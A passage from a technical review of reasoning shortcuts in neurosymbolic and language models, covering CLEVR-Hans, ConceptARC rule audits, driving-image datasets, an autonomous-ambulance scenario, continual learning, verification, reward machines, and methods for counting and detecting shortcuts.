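A model can also read its concepts correctly and then base its decision on the wrong one. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, built the CLEVR-Hans images to test for this. The computer-generated images fall into three classes. Images in the first class contain a large cube and a large cylinder, and the cube is always grey in the training and validation images. Images in the second class contain a small sphere that is always metal in training but can also be rubber in the test images. The third class has no such misleading feature.

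Stammer and colleagues built a neurosymbolic model with a perception network that lists each object's shape, size, colour and material, and a second neural network that learned to classify scenes from these lists. They had already trained the perception network on labelled objects, and it was nearly perfect. They compared the model with an ordinary image network and then corrected the explanations of both.

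| Model | Validation, same bias as training | Test, bias removed |
|---|---|---|
| image network | 99.6% | 70.3% |
| image network, heat maps corrected | 99.7% | 70.8% |
| neurosymbolic model | 98.6% | 81.7% |
| neurosymbolic model, explanations corrected | 100% | 91.3% |

The neurosymbolic model recognised only 53% of the test pictures in the first class. It could identify the colour and shape of a cube, so the errors came mainly from the rule it had learned to apply to them. This matches a joint reasoning shortcut in which the concepts are correct but the rule is wrong.

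To correct the explanations, the researchers calculated how much each attribute contributed to the decision and penalised the model for departing from the attributes named in the true class rule. With the image network, they could only mark the relevant objects in the picture. A heat map can show that the network relies on the cube, but not whether it relies on the cube's shape or its colour, which explains why the correction hardly helped. (It did help in a version with seven classes, raising test accuracy from 84.5% to 89.3%.)

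With perfectly read attributes and corrected explanations, the second network's test accuracy was almost perfect. Most of the errors that remained at 91.3% accuracy therefore came from misread objects. The correction was generous because it specified which attributes belong to each rule, and a real user would have to know them to make the same correction.

Stammer and colleagues also tried a weaker correction, a single instruction for all classes never to use the colour grey. It removed most of the shortcut in the first class, where accuracy rose from 53.0% to 83.5%. But average accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%, which implies that accuracy on the other two fell from about 96% to 83%.

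### Puzzles solved with unintended rules

Language models can state their rules in words, which allows a different kind of audit. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, used ConceptARC, a set of 480 visual puzzles about simple ideas such as "above and below" or "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must apply the same change to a new grid. ConceptARC is related to ARC-AGI, a well-known test of abstract reasoning, but is easier.

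The researchers asked each model for both the new grid and the rule, then classified each rule by hand as intended, unintended but still fitting the examples, or wrong. In this version of the test, the models received the grids as text, with a digit for each colour, and could run Python code. The last three columns cover only puzzles where the model's grid was correct.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule |
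|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| humans | 73% | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% |

Many unintended rules relied on the arbitrary digits that stood for the colours. In one puzzle, the task is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule sorted the objects by size, broke ties by colour number, and removed the first two. It fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. In another puzzle, Claude identified the bottom shape in a stack as the one that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. That rule would have worked on all the puzzle's test grids.

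o3 was slightly more accurate than the human participants. When a correct grid counts only if its rule was an intended one, o3 scores 55% and people score between 54% and 68%. The human score is a range because the researchers could not classify 19% of the human rules, and the table leaves those out. People were probably ahead on this measure, but the data don't establish that. The comparison is also uneven because people saw coloured pictures and had no colour numbers to exploit.

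Accuracy can also understate how often a model finds the intended rule. When o3 received the puzzles as images, it produced only 29.2% of the grids correctly but stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles. It often understood the rule but misread or miscopied the grid.

A model may not have used the rule it states. Beger and colleagues checked whether each stated rule matched the grid the model had produced, and 92% to 98% did in the text version. This excludes many invented explanations, but several rules can produce the same grid. The human judgements are also somewhat uncertain, since pairs of annotators agreed on about 85% of the rules in a sample.

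Beger and colleagues tested a newer model's reliance on digits directly by replacing the digits 0 to 9 in the public ARC-AGI puzzles with symbols such as "!" and "&", which leaves every intended rule unchanged. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on ARC-AGI-1 fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it fell from 22.5% to 16.8% and from 23.5% to 13.5%. Beger and colleagues conclude that the model had overfitted to the digits. It may use numerical shortcuts, or it may be less practised with grids of symbols, and the two are hard to separate without a count of its rules. Stronger models have since replaced all four of these models, so the percentages don't describe the systems of late 2026.

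Unintended rules resemble joint reasoning shortcuts because the model chooses both the concepts, such as colour numbers instead of objects, and a rule that fits them to the examples. But the cause is different, because the model does not train on the puzzle and has only a few examples, which many rules would fit. One more example with different colour numbers would eliminate a numerical rule, whereas more data of the same kind cannot eliminate a joint reasoning shortcut.

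### Symbols that people cannot see

Adam Stein and colleagues use the term *symbol hallucination*, in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, for a fault that can arise when a person writes the program. They compared two ways of supplying symbols to a fixed program. One was to train a perception network through the program, using only the final answers, and the other was to ask a pretrained model such as Gemini 2.0 Flash for the symbols. The hallucinations came from the trained network, not the pretrained model.

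In naming plants from photographs of leaves, the best trained system was 31 percentage points more accurate than the best prompted one. The program was a decision tree from a forestry database that uses the leaf's edge, shape and texture. To find out where the advantage came from, Stein and colleagues looked at the leaves that the trained network got right and Gemini got wrong. The trained network's symbols were correct in only 16% of these cases. The figure was 0% on a task about family relations and 14% on one about computer-generated scenes.

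The sample contains only cases in which Gemini failed, so these figures are not error rates for all the trained network's answers. Some of those cases, like the puzzle about Benjamin and Timothy, involve a faulty program.

The leaf figure also depends on what people can see in a photograph. Most of the people the researchers consulted rejected the network's description of the leaf's edge (58.8%) and shape (60.0%), and they hardly agreed with each other about its texture. A finely toothed edge may be correct for the species yet invisible in the picture. In that case, the network may have recognised the plant by its general appearance and learned to output whatever attributes lead the tree to that plant. The explanation would then describe the species correctly, but the network would not have derived it from the leaf.

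A symbol hallucination is an ordinary reasoning shortcut when the program is correct, but not when it is faulty, because the usual definition assumes correct rules. It is not a joint reasoning shortcut in either case, since the program does not change during training.

### What an audit needs

Distinguishing the two 3dshapes models that look perfect requires an intervention, because neither label accuracy nor concept labels can separate them. Intervening requires access to the concept layer, and the model's decision must depend on that layer. Counterfactual inputs, such as cubes in every colour or grids with new symbols, also work on models that outsiders can only query, but someone must first suspect which feature to change. Chang and colleagues needed the training code because the leaked digits had taught the successful SATNet runs the correct concepts, so they would have found nothing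 wrong by testing those concepts.

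## Evidence from driving images, new tasks, verification and reinforcement learning

A reasoning shortcut can cause an accident even when the model gets every answer right on its training task, because people also use the model's concepts for other purposes. An engineer may attach new rules to an old perception network, prove a safety property about its outputs, or read its explanations after a crash. Accuracy on the original training labels doesn't measure how well the concepts work for any of these uses.

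In the notation of the counting theorem, a shortcut α satisfies β(α(g)) = β(g) for every true concept vector g in the training data. If someone replaces the rules β with new rules β′, all the decisions are right only if

β′(α(g)) = β′(g) for every situation g in which the new rules will run.

Whether a shortcut is harmful therefore depends on how the model is used. Confusing pedestrians with red lights is harmless under a rule that treats the two alike, but can cause harm under a rule that treats them differently. Showing that shortcuts are dangerous requires evidence that trained models learn such confusions and that some realistic new use requires telling the confused concepts apart.

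### Real driving images

The dashcam example is a simplified version of BDD-OIA, a dataset that Yiran Xu and colleagues published in 2020. The dataset's frames come from a large collection of driving videos assembled at Berkeley and show complicated scenes in which several actions are possible. Bortolotti and colleagues report 16,082 training images, 2,270 validation images and 4,572 test images. Annotators labeled each frame with four actions and 21 yes-or-no concepts, which the rules connect as follows.

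| Action | Concepts in favour | Concepts against |
|---|---|---|
| forward | green light, traffic to follow, clear road | anything that requires a stop |
| stop | red light, traffic sign, car, person, rider, other obstacle | – |
| turn left | left lane, green light for the left, traffic to follow on the left | no left lane, obstacle on the left, solid line on the left |
| turn right | the same three on the right | the same three on the right |

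In their 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on the actions alone. They chose it because it was the only method they studied that guarantees that the output obeys the rules. For comparison, they tested two models trained on concept labels. One was a perception network trained only on those labels, with DeepProbLog's rules added afterwards. The other was a concept bottleneck model that adds some unnamed concepts and learns to predict actions from concepts. The table gives F1 scores on the test images, averaged over ten runs.

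| Model | Trained on | Action score | Concept score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | actions | 71.4% | 39.4% |
| Perception network with rules added | concepts | 64.8% | 60.3% |
| Concept bottleneck with extra concepts | both | 70.8% | 62.1% |

DeepProbLog and the concept bottleneck model have almost the same action score, but their concept scores are 23 percentage points apart. Testing only actions would miss this difference. Across DeepProbLog's runs, action scores also varied much less than concept scores, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 6.2 points. The playing-card experiment produced the same pattern.

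A shortcut explains only part of DeepProbLog's low concept score. Even the network trained directly on concept labels reached only 60.3%, so the images are hard to read or the annotations are unreliable. The lack of concept labels accounts for the gap of roughly 21 points between that network and DeepProbLog.

That same network has the lowest action score in the table, so a developer who chose between the two rule-based models by their driving decisions would pick the one with much worse concepts. Faulty annotations are one likely reason for the low score. Marconato and colleagues found that in many frames labelled "turn left", the annotators had marked none of the concepts that would permit a left turn. A network that reproduces those annotations cannot reach the right action, but one trained on actions can learn to predict whichever concept leads to it.

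Marconato and colleagues compared DeepProbLog's whole concept vectors with the true ones on the training images to see what it had confused. For some actions, the network gave the same output vector whatever the true vector was, as if the reason for the action were the same in every image. This concept collapse on real photographs is the most direct evidence that the fault occurs outside toy tasks.

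This evidence is still weaker than that from the digit experiments. A reasoning shortcut in the strict sense fits the training labels as well as possible, and a test score of 71.4% does not show how close these models came to that. Neither the average over 21 concepts nor the comparison of whole vectors shows how often the network reported a pedestrian as a red light, which is one confusion the rules allow.

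The rules certainly allow a great deal. Marconato and colleagues count the maps that would keep every action right as

7⁷ · 280²⁸⁰ · (7⁷ · 57⁵⁷)²

which is about 10⁹⁰³. The first two factors come from "forward" and "stop", and the squared factor comes from the two turns. This number assumes a network that can learn any map, and data in which the true concepts always determine the action. Bortolotti and colleagues leave BDD-OIA out of the tasks that their counting program can handle, because it does not meet the theorem's assumptions.

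### An ambulance that may cross red lights

The best-known illustration of the danger reuses the perception network in an autonomous ambulance. Marconato and colleagues presented it as a diagram in 2023 and spelled out the new rule in a later overview. In an emergency, the ambulance may ignore red lights and proceed if no pedestrians are on the street.

Suppose the network reports every pedestrian as a red light and never outputs "pedestrian". If someone steps into the road during an emergency, the rule layer ignores the red light, receives no report of a pedestrian, and correctly applies its rules to output "go".

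Other shortcuts that are equally good under the ordinary rule have different consequences in an emergency. The next table compares three faulty networks. The first classifies pedestrians as red lights, the second swaps the two concepts, and the third classifies red lights as pedestrians.

| In the frame | Correct decision | Pedestrians become red lights | Concepts swapped | Red lights become pedestrians |
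|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | go | go | go | go |
| red light only | go | go | stop | stop |
| pedestrian only | stop | go | go | stop |
| both | stop | go | stop | stop |

If the four kinds of frame are equally common, the first two networks are each right half the time. But the first makes two dangerous errors, while the second makes one dangerous error and one that only delays the ambulance. The third makes a single error, also a delay. Under the ordinary rule, all three networks have perfect label accuracy, so training on the labels does not favor the safest one.

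The ambulance scenario is a constructed test that involved no driving, real or simulated. Among these works, only Bortolotti and colleagues ran it as an experiment, in which their models labelled still images from SDD-OIA, the computer-generated counterpart of BDD-OIA. Their software generates each image by first picking the actions, then a set of concepts that justifies them, and then the objects that display those concepts. Every image therefore has definite concepts and one right set of actions, which BDD-OIA cannot guarantee. For the ambulance test, they rendered 1,000 images and added an "emergency" variable that switches between the ordinary rules and the alternative ones.

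The drop in DeepProbLog's action score in this test is consistent with confused concepts. So is its average concept collapse of 0.86 before the rules changed, which means it left most of the possible combinations of concepts unused. However, the ordinary neural network's score fell the most, from 0.93 to 0.47, and that network has no rule layer to update. A fall in the score is therefore not specific to reasoning shortcuts. The score also averages over all four actions, so it doesn't show how often a model chose to drive at a pedestrian.

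### Concepts that fail on the next task

In *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023) studied models that learn tasks one after another. Each task brings new rules or new data but uses the same underlying concepts. Networks that learn this way suffer from catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task overwrites what they learned before. A common remedy is rehearsal, which stores a few old examples and mixes them into later training. One strong version, dark experience replay (DER), also stores the model's earlier outputs and trains the model to keep reproducing them.

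Their first experiment used a task without shortcuts. It split digit addition into nine stages, the first with the sums 0 and 1, the next with 2 and 3, and so on. After the last stage, DeepProbLog with DER got 68.3% of the sums and 81.3% of the digits right over all nine stages. A concept bottleneck model with the same rehearsal method reached 18.6% and 53.1%, even though it had concept labels for 10% of the images and DeepProbLog had none. Fixed rules therefore help a great deal when the labels determine the concepts, because later training can change how the model recognizes digits but not how it adds them.

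The second experiment had only two stages. The first contained the four sums of even digits from MNIST-EvenOdd, which allow shortcuts. The second stage contained all pairs of odd digits. This is one of the wrong readings that fit both stages:

| True digit | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's reading | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |

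The network reads 4 + 8 as 5 + 7 and correctly gets 12, but it reads 4 + 3 as 5 + 3 and gets 8 instead of 7. As long as the odd digits are read correctly, every shortcut that fits the sums of even digits fails when an even digit is added to an odd one.

The researchers tested the models on 4,000 examples of combinations that appeared in neither stage, such as an even digit with an odd one. Without concept labels, accuracy was about 10%. This is close to the score expected from the arithmetic, because the models still get a few of the unseen pairs right, such as 0 + 8, when one error cancels the other.

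A third experiment replaced the digits with computer-generated objects. Each image shows two objects, and the model has to classify them as matching in colour, in shape, in both or in neither. There are five stages, each with two colours and two shapes that appear in no other stage. If one stage has grey and red objects and the next has green and blue ones, a network can use one symbol for grey and green and another for red and blue, and still answer every question in both stages correctly. It fails only when an image pairs two colours that share a symbol, such as grey and green.

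On new combinations of familiar objects, accuracy without concept labels was about 25%, roughly what guessing among four answers would give. The confused concepts did not directly affect accuracy on the questions from the five stages. This makes the result easier to interpret than the one for digits, where accuracy on the familiar sums also fell and ordinary forgetting may explain part of the failure.

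Comparing DER with a second method, COOL, helps to identify the cause. DER rehearses the model's answers, while COOL also rehearses its concepts, by penalising the network when its concept probabilities for a stored image drift from the earlier ones. Both methods received the same rules and the same small share of concept labels. With DER, the network learned good concepts from the labels in one stage, but the next stage corrupted them. DER's concept accuracy ended between 20% and 50%, and its accuracy on new combinations between 10% and 30%. COOL was about 40 percentage points better on new combinations of digits and about 60 points better on new combinations of objects. Labels for 1% of the images, about 30 per stage for the digits and 12 for the objects, were enough for COOL to find good concepts.

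Reusing learned concepts in new tasks has the best experimental support of the ways a shortcut can cause harm. In the experiments, the rules stayed correct, the models did not have to recognise any new kind of object, and protecting the concepts prevented much of the failure. But the tasks are small, and the researchers chose the combinations in each stage to make shortcuts possible. It is unknown how often a natural series of tasks leaves gaps that allow shortcuts.

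### A proof about the symbol

Some safety engineers want more than test scores, and neurosymbolic verification lets a designer state a requirement in terms of concepts and prove that a trained model meets it. The overview by Marconato and colleagues gives the example of checking that an autonomous vehicle always stops when there is a pedestrian on the road, but warns that wrongly grounded concepts undermine the result.

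| Step | Statement | Support |
|---|---|---|
| proved | If the network outputs "pedestrian", the car stops. | the rule layer |
| assumed | If a pedestrian is on the road, the network outputs "pedestrian". | correct grounding |
| wanted | If a pedestrian is on the road, the car stops. | both statements above |

The proof covers only the first step. For the ambulance network that never outputs "pedestrian", the proved statement is vacuously true because its condition never holds. An engineer might catch this by checking that the condition is sometimes true, but the network that swaps the concepts would pass that check. It outputs "pedestrian" at every red light, the ambulance stops each time, and the proved statement holds in every case. But when a real pedestrian is on the road and there is no red light, the network outputs "red light" and the ambulance drives on.

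Under the ordinary rule, both networks stop for every pedestrian, so the statement the engineer wanted happens to be true even though the assumption is false. The engineer would have a valid proof and a car that passed every test, and would discover the missing step only after the rules changed.

A proof of the first step is still worth having, because it leaves only one way to fail. Once it is in place,

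P(car goes | pedestrian) ≤ P(no "pedestrian" output | pedestrian)

The right-hand side is the network's miss rate, which has to be measured on images with hand-marked pedestrians. If the network detects all of 3,000 randomly chosen pedestrians, the miss rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, for frames like those in the test. So even with a rigorous proof about the symbol, the claim about the street is a statistical estimate.

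Explanations can mislead for the same reason. After a collision, the ambulance's log would record an emergency, a red light and no pedestrian as the reasons for driving on. An investigator might conclude that the camera had missed the pedestrian, when the perception network had responded to the pedestrian but applied the wrong label. The investigator would then look for a fault in the camera and leave the network unchanged.

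A readable explanation can also help expose the fault. Anyone who compared a few explanations from ordinary drives with the video would notice red lights reported where there are no traffic lights.

For both verification and explanation, we can show by logic alone that the gap exists, but not how often engineers overlook it.

### Swapped symbols in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, which can take the place of labels. A shortcut is then a wrong interpretation of the environment that still predicts every reward correctly.

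*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) notes that in many natural tasks, rewards depend on what the agent has already done as well as on where it is now. A *reward machine* handles these tasks by recording the agent's progress as a small set of states. It changes state when events such as "reached the door" occur, and each state carries a reward. An ordinary reward machine needs a reliable detector for these events. *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) removed that requirement by letting a neural network learn to recognise the events from the rewards alone.

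The agent moves around a grid inspired by Minecraft. Each cell is empty or holds a pickaxe, a gem, a door or lava. In one task, the agent must visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door in any order. The machine has eight states, one for each set of items already visited, and the reward rises with every new item. The agent knows the machine but not what a pickaxe or a door looks like.

The machine keeps a probability for each of its states. If pᵢ is the network's probability for symbol i in the current cell, and Mᵢ is the table of moves that symbol i causes, the update is

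new state probabilities = Σᵢ pᵢ · (old state probabilities × Mᵢ)

Suppose the agent enters the pickaxe cell first, and the network gives "pickaxe" a probability of 0.7 and "lava" 0.3. The machine is then in the state "pickaxe visited" with probability 0.7 and "lava visited" with probability 0.3. Both states carry the same reward because one item is done in each, so the reward provides no evidence about which reading is right.

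The agent then enters the lava cell, and the network gives "pickaxe" 0.3 and "lava" 0.7. The machine now gives the state "both visited" a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. The actual reward shows that the agent has visited two different items, so training pushes this probability towards 1 by making the two readings more distinct. From this starting point, the network learns the right names. If the initial probabilities had been reversed, the sum would also have been 0.58, and training would have pushed the network just as strongly towards the swapped names.

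Exploration cannot remove this ambiguity because it depends only on the task's definition. Umili and colleagues call such a mapping an *unremovable reasoning shortcut*. Of the 5⁵ = 3,125 ways to map the five symbols to one another, 24 predict every reward correctly in the task above. The three items can exchange names in six ways, and each of these can be combined with four ways to map the gem and the empty cell, neither of which affects the reward. If the agent has to visit the three items in a fixed order, exchanging their names no longer predicts every reward, and only the four mappings that differ on the gem and the empty cell remain.

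Umili and colleagues wrote a program that finds these readings. It starts with very short sequences of events, discards every map that already gives a wrong reward, and lengthens the sequences only where the outcome could still change. It found an average of 27.3 maps per task for tasks that only required visits, in free or fixed order, and 6 for tasks that also had cells to avoid, so the more demanding tasks left fewer ways to confuse the symbols.

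Umili and colleagues compared their agents with agents whose reward machines had the correct event detector from the start. Over five runs in each setting, the neural version earned nearly the same rewards, particularly when the agent received its coordinates instead of a picture. But an agent with swapped symbols could earn equally high rewards in its own task, so these results don't show whether the network labeled the cells correctly.

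Transfer to a new task is different, for example when a network that has swapped "pickaxe" and "lava" is used in a task where the agent must reach the pickaxe and never touch the lava.

| Cell | Network's symbol | Old task, by the machine | Old task, in truth | New task, by the machine | New task, in truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pickaxe | lava | progress | progress | failure | success |
| lava | pickaxe | progress | progress | success | failure |
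| door | door | progress | progress | no effect | no effect |

Under this reward machine, the agent should walk straight into the lava. If the environment supplies the new rewards and the network keeps learning, the network would start to correct the names after the first few mistakes. But a finished reward machine can also generate the rewards itself, without feedback from the environment, and Umili and colleagues list this among its uses. The agent would then receive full reward for entering the lava, and nothing in its training would reveal the error.

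This harm follows from the definition of the tasks but was not measured directly. The published curves show the rewards agents earned while training on a given task and don't include a transfer with swapped symbols. The continual-learning experiments are the closest test of the same mechanism.

### Where a reasoning shortcut does no harm

In some applications, there is good reason not to worry about reasoning shortcuts. For example, a parcel depot might use a model that sends a parcel to a clerk if it is torn or wet. If the network confuses torn parcels with wet ones, the model still sends the right parcels to the clerk. The confusion has no consequences as long as nobody reads the concepts, the rule never changes and the mix of parcels stays the same. Marconato and colleagues accept this point in their overview.

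On BDD-OIA, the network that learned its concepts from annotations chose the right actions 6.6 percentage points less often than the one that learned from actions alone. An operator who cared only about actions on frames like those would be right to prefer the model with the worse concepts. Concept labels also cost money, which the operator might spend better on more varied training images.

The argument fails if any one of its conditions fails, and each can fail without any change to the network. The depot might add a dryer and a rule that sends wet parcels to it. A customer might ask why a parcel was late and receive the wrong reason. In the experiment with coloured objects, new pairings of familiar objects were enough to cause the failure, even though the rules stayed the same. "Familiar data" therefore has to mean familiar combinations of concepts, which is a much stricter condition than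 familiar-looking images.

A road vehicle is unlikely to meet these conditions for long, because traffic produces rare combinations, manufacturers update their software, and investigators ask for explanations after an accident. These are good reasons to check such a system's concepts before relying on them. However, the experiments described here used datasets and simulations, and none shows a deployed neurosymbolic system failing because of a reasoning shortcut.

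## Ways to detect a shortcut before and after training

Label accuracy cannot reveal a reasoning shortcut, so developers who want to rely on a model's concepts need another check. Before training, they can search for wrong concept assignments that would still give the correct labels under the rules and the planned training data. After training, they can compare the network's concepts with human annotations. Without annotations, disagreement between several trained models can still show that the labels don't determine a concept.

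### Counting the solutions of a formula

The countrss program, which Bortolotti and colleagues published with their benchmark suite, builds a logical formula whose solutions are the readings that give the correct label for every training example, then counts those solutions.

For MNIST-Half, the task with four sums of the digits 0 to 4, the formula needs 25 yes-or-no variables, each standing for a statement such as "the network reads every 3 as a 2". One set of conditions gives each true digit exactly one reading, which leaves 5⁵ = 3,125 candidates. The other conditions require every training sum to be correct, so the readings of 2 and 3 must add up to 5, for example. Only the correct reading and the two shortcuts listed earlier meet all the conditions.

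The countrss program uses existing solvers to count the solutions of logical formulas, exactly on small tasks and approximately on large ones. For inputs with several kinds of concept, extra variables record which learned concept depends on which true one, so the count can include a network that confuses shape with colour. The program relies on the assumptions of the counting theorem, which BDD-OIA does not meet.

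Bortolotti and colleagues give counts for two rules on three bits.

| Training data | AND | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| one example | 48 or 336, depending on its label | 192 |
| all eight combinations | 6 | 24 |

A reader can check these numbers by hand. If each learned bit depends on one true bit, there are 3! = 6 ways to pair them up. The network can then keep each bit, flip it, or fix it at 0 or 1, which gives 6 × 4³ = 384 candidates before training. With all eight examples, AND allows only the six reorderings. XOR also allows the network to flip either no bits or any two, so it has 6 × 4 = 24 solutions. Bortolotti and colleagues call these totals shortcuts, but both include the correct reading, so AND has 5 shortcuts and XOR has 23.

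The count depends heavily on which maps the network is assumed to learn. For the same XOR task, 65,536 maps fit if the network can learn any map. In the dashcam task, if each learned concept can depend on only one true concept, two maps remain, the correct one and the swap. This restriction excludes the network that reports every pedestrian as a red light, because its "red light" output depends on two true concepts. A count of zero is therefore reassuring only if the real network satisfies the restriction.

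### Searching for one wrong reading

A solver can decide whether a task has any shortcut without counting them all. The 2026 procedure by Takemura and colleagues gives an answer set solver the rules as forbidden combinations, such as any readings of 2 and 3 that do not add up to 5. It also forbids the correct reading, and the solver then searches for a solution. Any solution it finds is a shortcut. If the solver proves that none exists, the task has no shortcuts of the kind considered.

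They ran the procedure on eight tasks, stopping at 10,000 solutions. Each search took about half a second or less.

| Task | Shortcuts, any reading | Shortcuts, one-to-one readings only |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 35 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 0 |
| CLE4EVR | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| Kand-Logic | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
| BDD-OIA | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |
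| SDD-OIA | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

The count of 35 shortcuts for MNIST-EvenOdd matches the earlier hand count. The only one-to-one shortcut in that task swaps 0 with 5, 1 with 6, 2 with 7, 3 with 8 and 4 with 9. It turns 4 + 8 into 9 + 3, and it gives the correct sum for all 16 training pairs even though every digit is wrong.

The published procedure considers only one-to-one readings, so it would find no shortcuts in MNIST-Half, although NeurASP and the matrix method probably learned shortcuts there. A developer should use the "any reading" version unless the network's design prevents two digits from sharing a symbol.

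Takemura and colleagues argue that countrss scales badly because it lists every true concept vector, and Kand-Logic, with 18 three-valued concepts, has about 387 million. However, their own procedure is fast partly because they made the tasks smaller. They used two to eight invented examples for the four tasks without handwritten digits, and cut Kand-Logic from 18 concepts to eight. Fewer examples rule out fewer readings, so a count of zero would still hold for the full dataset, but a large count might not. Their count for BDD-OIA therefore does not show how many shortcuts the real driving images allow.

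### How many concept labels settle the matter

If shortcuts remain, a person can identify the correct reading of the symbols by revealing the true meaning of a few of them. Takemura and colleagues give lower and upper bounds on how many must be revealed. With k shortcuts, there are k + 1 possible readings, and with r possible concept values, revealing a symbol has at most r outcomes. Identifying the correct reading therefore requires revealing at least log_r(k + 1) symbols, rounded up, but never more than the number of symbols on which the readings disagree.

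For MNIST-EvenOdd, the limits are 2 and 10. Two answers are enough if one is about an even digit and the other about an odd one, because the sums link all the even digits to each other and all the odd digits to each other. Takemura and colleagues recommend asking next about the symbol with the most possible readings left. After an answer about the 4, each even digit has only one possible reading left, so this rule picks an odd digit. A random choice from the other nine digits would pick an even one four times in nine, and that answer would add no information.

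The results for the driving tasks are much less favourable. On BDD-OIA, a procedure that fixed one concept at a time had to fix all 21 before no shortcuts remained. On SDD-OIA, which also has 21 concepts, the procedure reportedly still found shortcuts when it reached its limit of 100 rounds. This should be impossible because fixing every concept leaves only the correct reading, so the implementation probably differs from the published description.

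These limits also assume that a single answer identifies all images of a digit, but a real network needs more than one labelled image to change how it classifies that digit.

### Checking a trained network against concept labels

The most direct test of a trained network is to compare its concept predictions with hand-marked concepts on a set of images. The set can be small. If a network reads digits with 95% accuracy and its errors are independent, it would misread three random images of the same digit about once in 8,000 tries, whereas a network with a shortcut that changes that digit would misread all three.

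Concept accuracy shows how often a model gets concepts wrong, and a confusion matrix shows which errors it makes. Each row of the matrix is a true concept vector and each column is a predicted one. This is the matrix for a dashcam network that swaps pedestrians and red lights.

| In the frame | Output: neither | Output: red light | Output: pedestrian | Output: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
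| red light only | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| pedestrian only | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| both | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The collapse measure of Bortolotti and colleagues summarises such a matrix as 1 − p/m, where m is the number of columns and p is the number with at least one entry above zero. The swapping network uses all four columns, so its collapse is 0, the same as for a perfect network. The network that reports every pedestrian as a red light uses only two columns, so its collapse is 0.5, yet its concept accuracy is 62.5%, compared with 50% for the swapping network. Collapse also fails to detect the MNIST-EvenOdd shortcut that exchanges each digit with the one five places away.

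Noise can also hide collapse. A column counts as used once a single image lands in it, so a network that relies on two digits and makes a few stray errors may appear to use all ten. Bortolotti and colleagues warn of the opposite error for ordinary networks, where researchers have to extract the concepts from internal activity. A poor extraction can make a network seem to merge concepts that it keeps apart.

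Average concept accuracy can also mislead. Bortolotti and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on the XOR of four handwritten bits, with a separate network for each bit. Over five runs, label accuracy was 99% and concept accuracy was 51%, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. The narrow spread suggests that each run flipped two of the four bits, as six of the eight readings that fit the labels do. Bortolotti and colleagues took the result as a sign that the models had no preference between the correct reading and the shortcut, but a mix of fully correct and fully flipped runs would have produced some scores near 100% and others near 0%. If a run flipped two bits, a single confusion matrix for all the bits would resemble random guessing, while a separate matrix for each bit would show two correct bits and two reversed ones.

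None of these measures can detect reliance on a spurious feature, such as the brake lights below a red light, if the labelled images contain it too.

### Comparing models when nobody has marked the concepts

If the labels don't determine a concept, different training runs may learn different versions of it. van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, trained the same model 20 times on XOR with two handwritten digits. All 20 runs learned to predict the labels, but only nine classified the digits correctly. The other 11 swapped 0 and 1.

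Two runs with different readings of the digits would disagree on every digit while agreeing on every label. Comparing them proves that the labels do not determine the digits, and it requires no concept labels. Disagreement alone is weaker evidence, because runs can also disagree on blurred images or after failed training, so the comparison should include only runs and images for which the predicted labels are correct. If the models learn their own rules, their symbols must be matched first, since two correct models can assign different symbols to the same digit.

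A few runs may all agree by chance. If each run is equally likely to learn either of two readings, five independent runs would all agree about 6% of the time.

BEARS, which Emanuele Marconato and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes such agreement less likely. It trains an ensemble of perception networks that all use the same rules. Besides fitting the labels, each network has an incentive to give different concept probabilities from the ensemble's running average. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the difference:

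KL(p, q) = Σ_c p(c) ln(p(c)/q(c))

Suppose for one XOR image the average q gives probability 0.99 to (1, 0) and 0.01 to (0, 1). A new network that gives the same probabilities has a divergence of 0, and one that swaps them has a divergence of 4.5. Both predict the label perfectly, so the diversity term favours the second.

The ensemble then averages its members' probabilities for whole concept vectors. If one network is certain of (1, 0) and another is certain of (0, 1), each vector gets probability 0.5, and the label is still certain. Averaging the probabilities for each digit first and then multiplying them would also give (0, 0) and (1, 1) a probability of 0.25 each.

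### Why independent concepts cannot express the right doubt

A single network that treats concepts as independent has the same problem as that second way of averaging. It cannot split its probability evenly between (1, 0) and (0, 1), because giving each digit a 0.5 probability of being 1 also puts 0.25 on each of (1, 1) and (0, 0). Ruling out both of those pairs requires one digit's probability of being 1 to be zero and the other's to be one. An independent network that assigns probability 1 to the label must therefore also assign probability 1 to a single value for each digit, even though nothing in its training supports that certainty.

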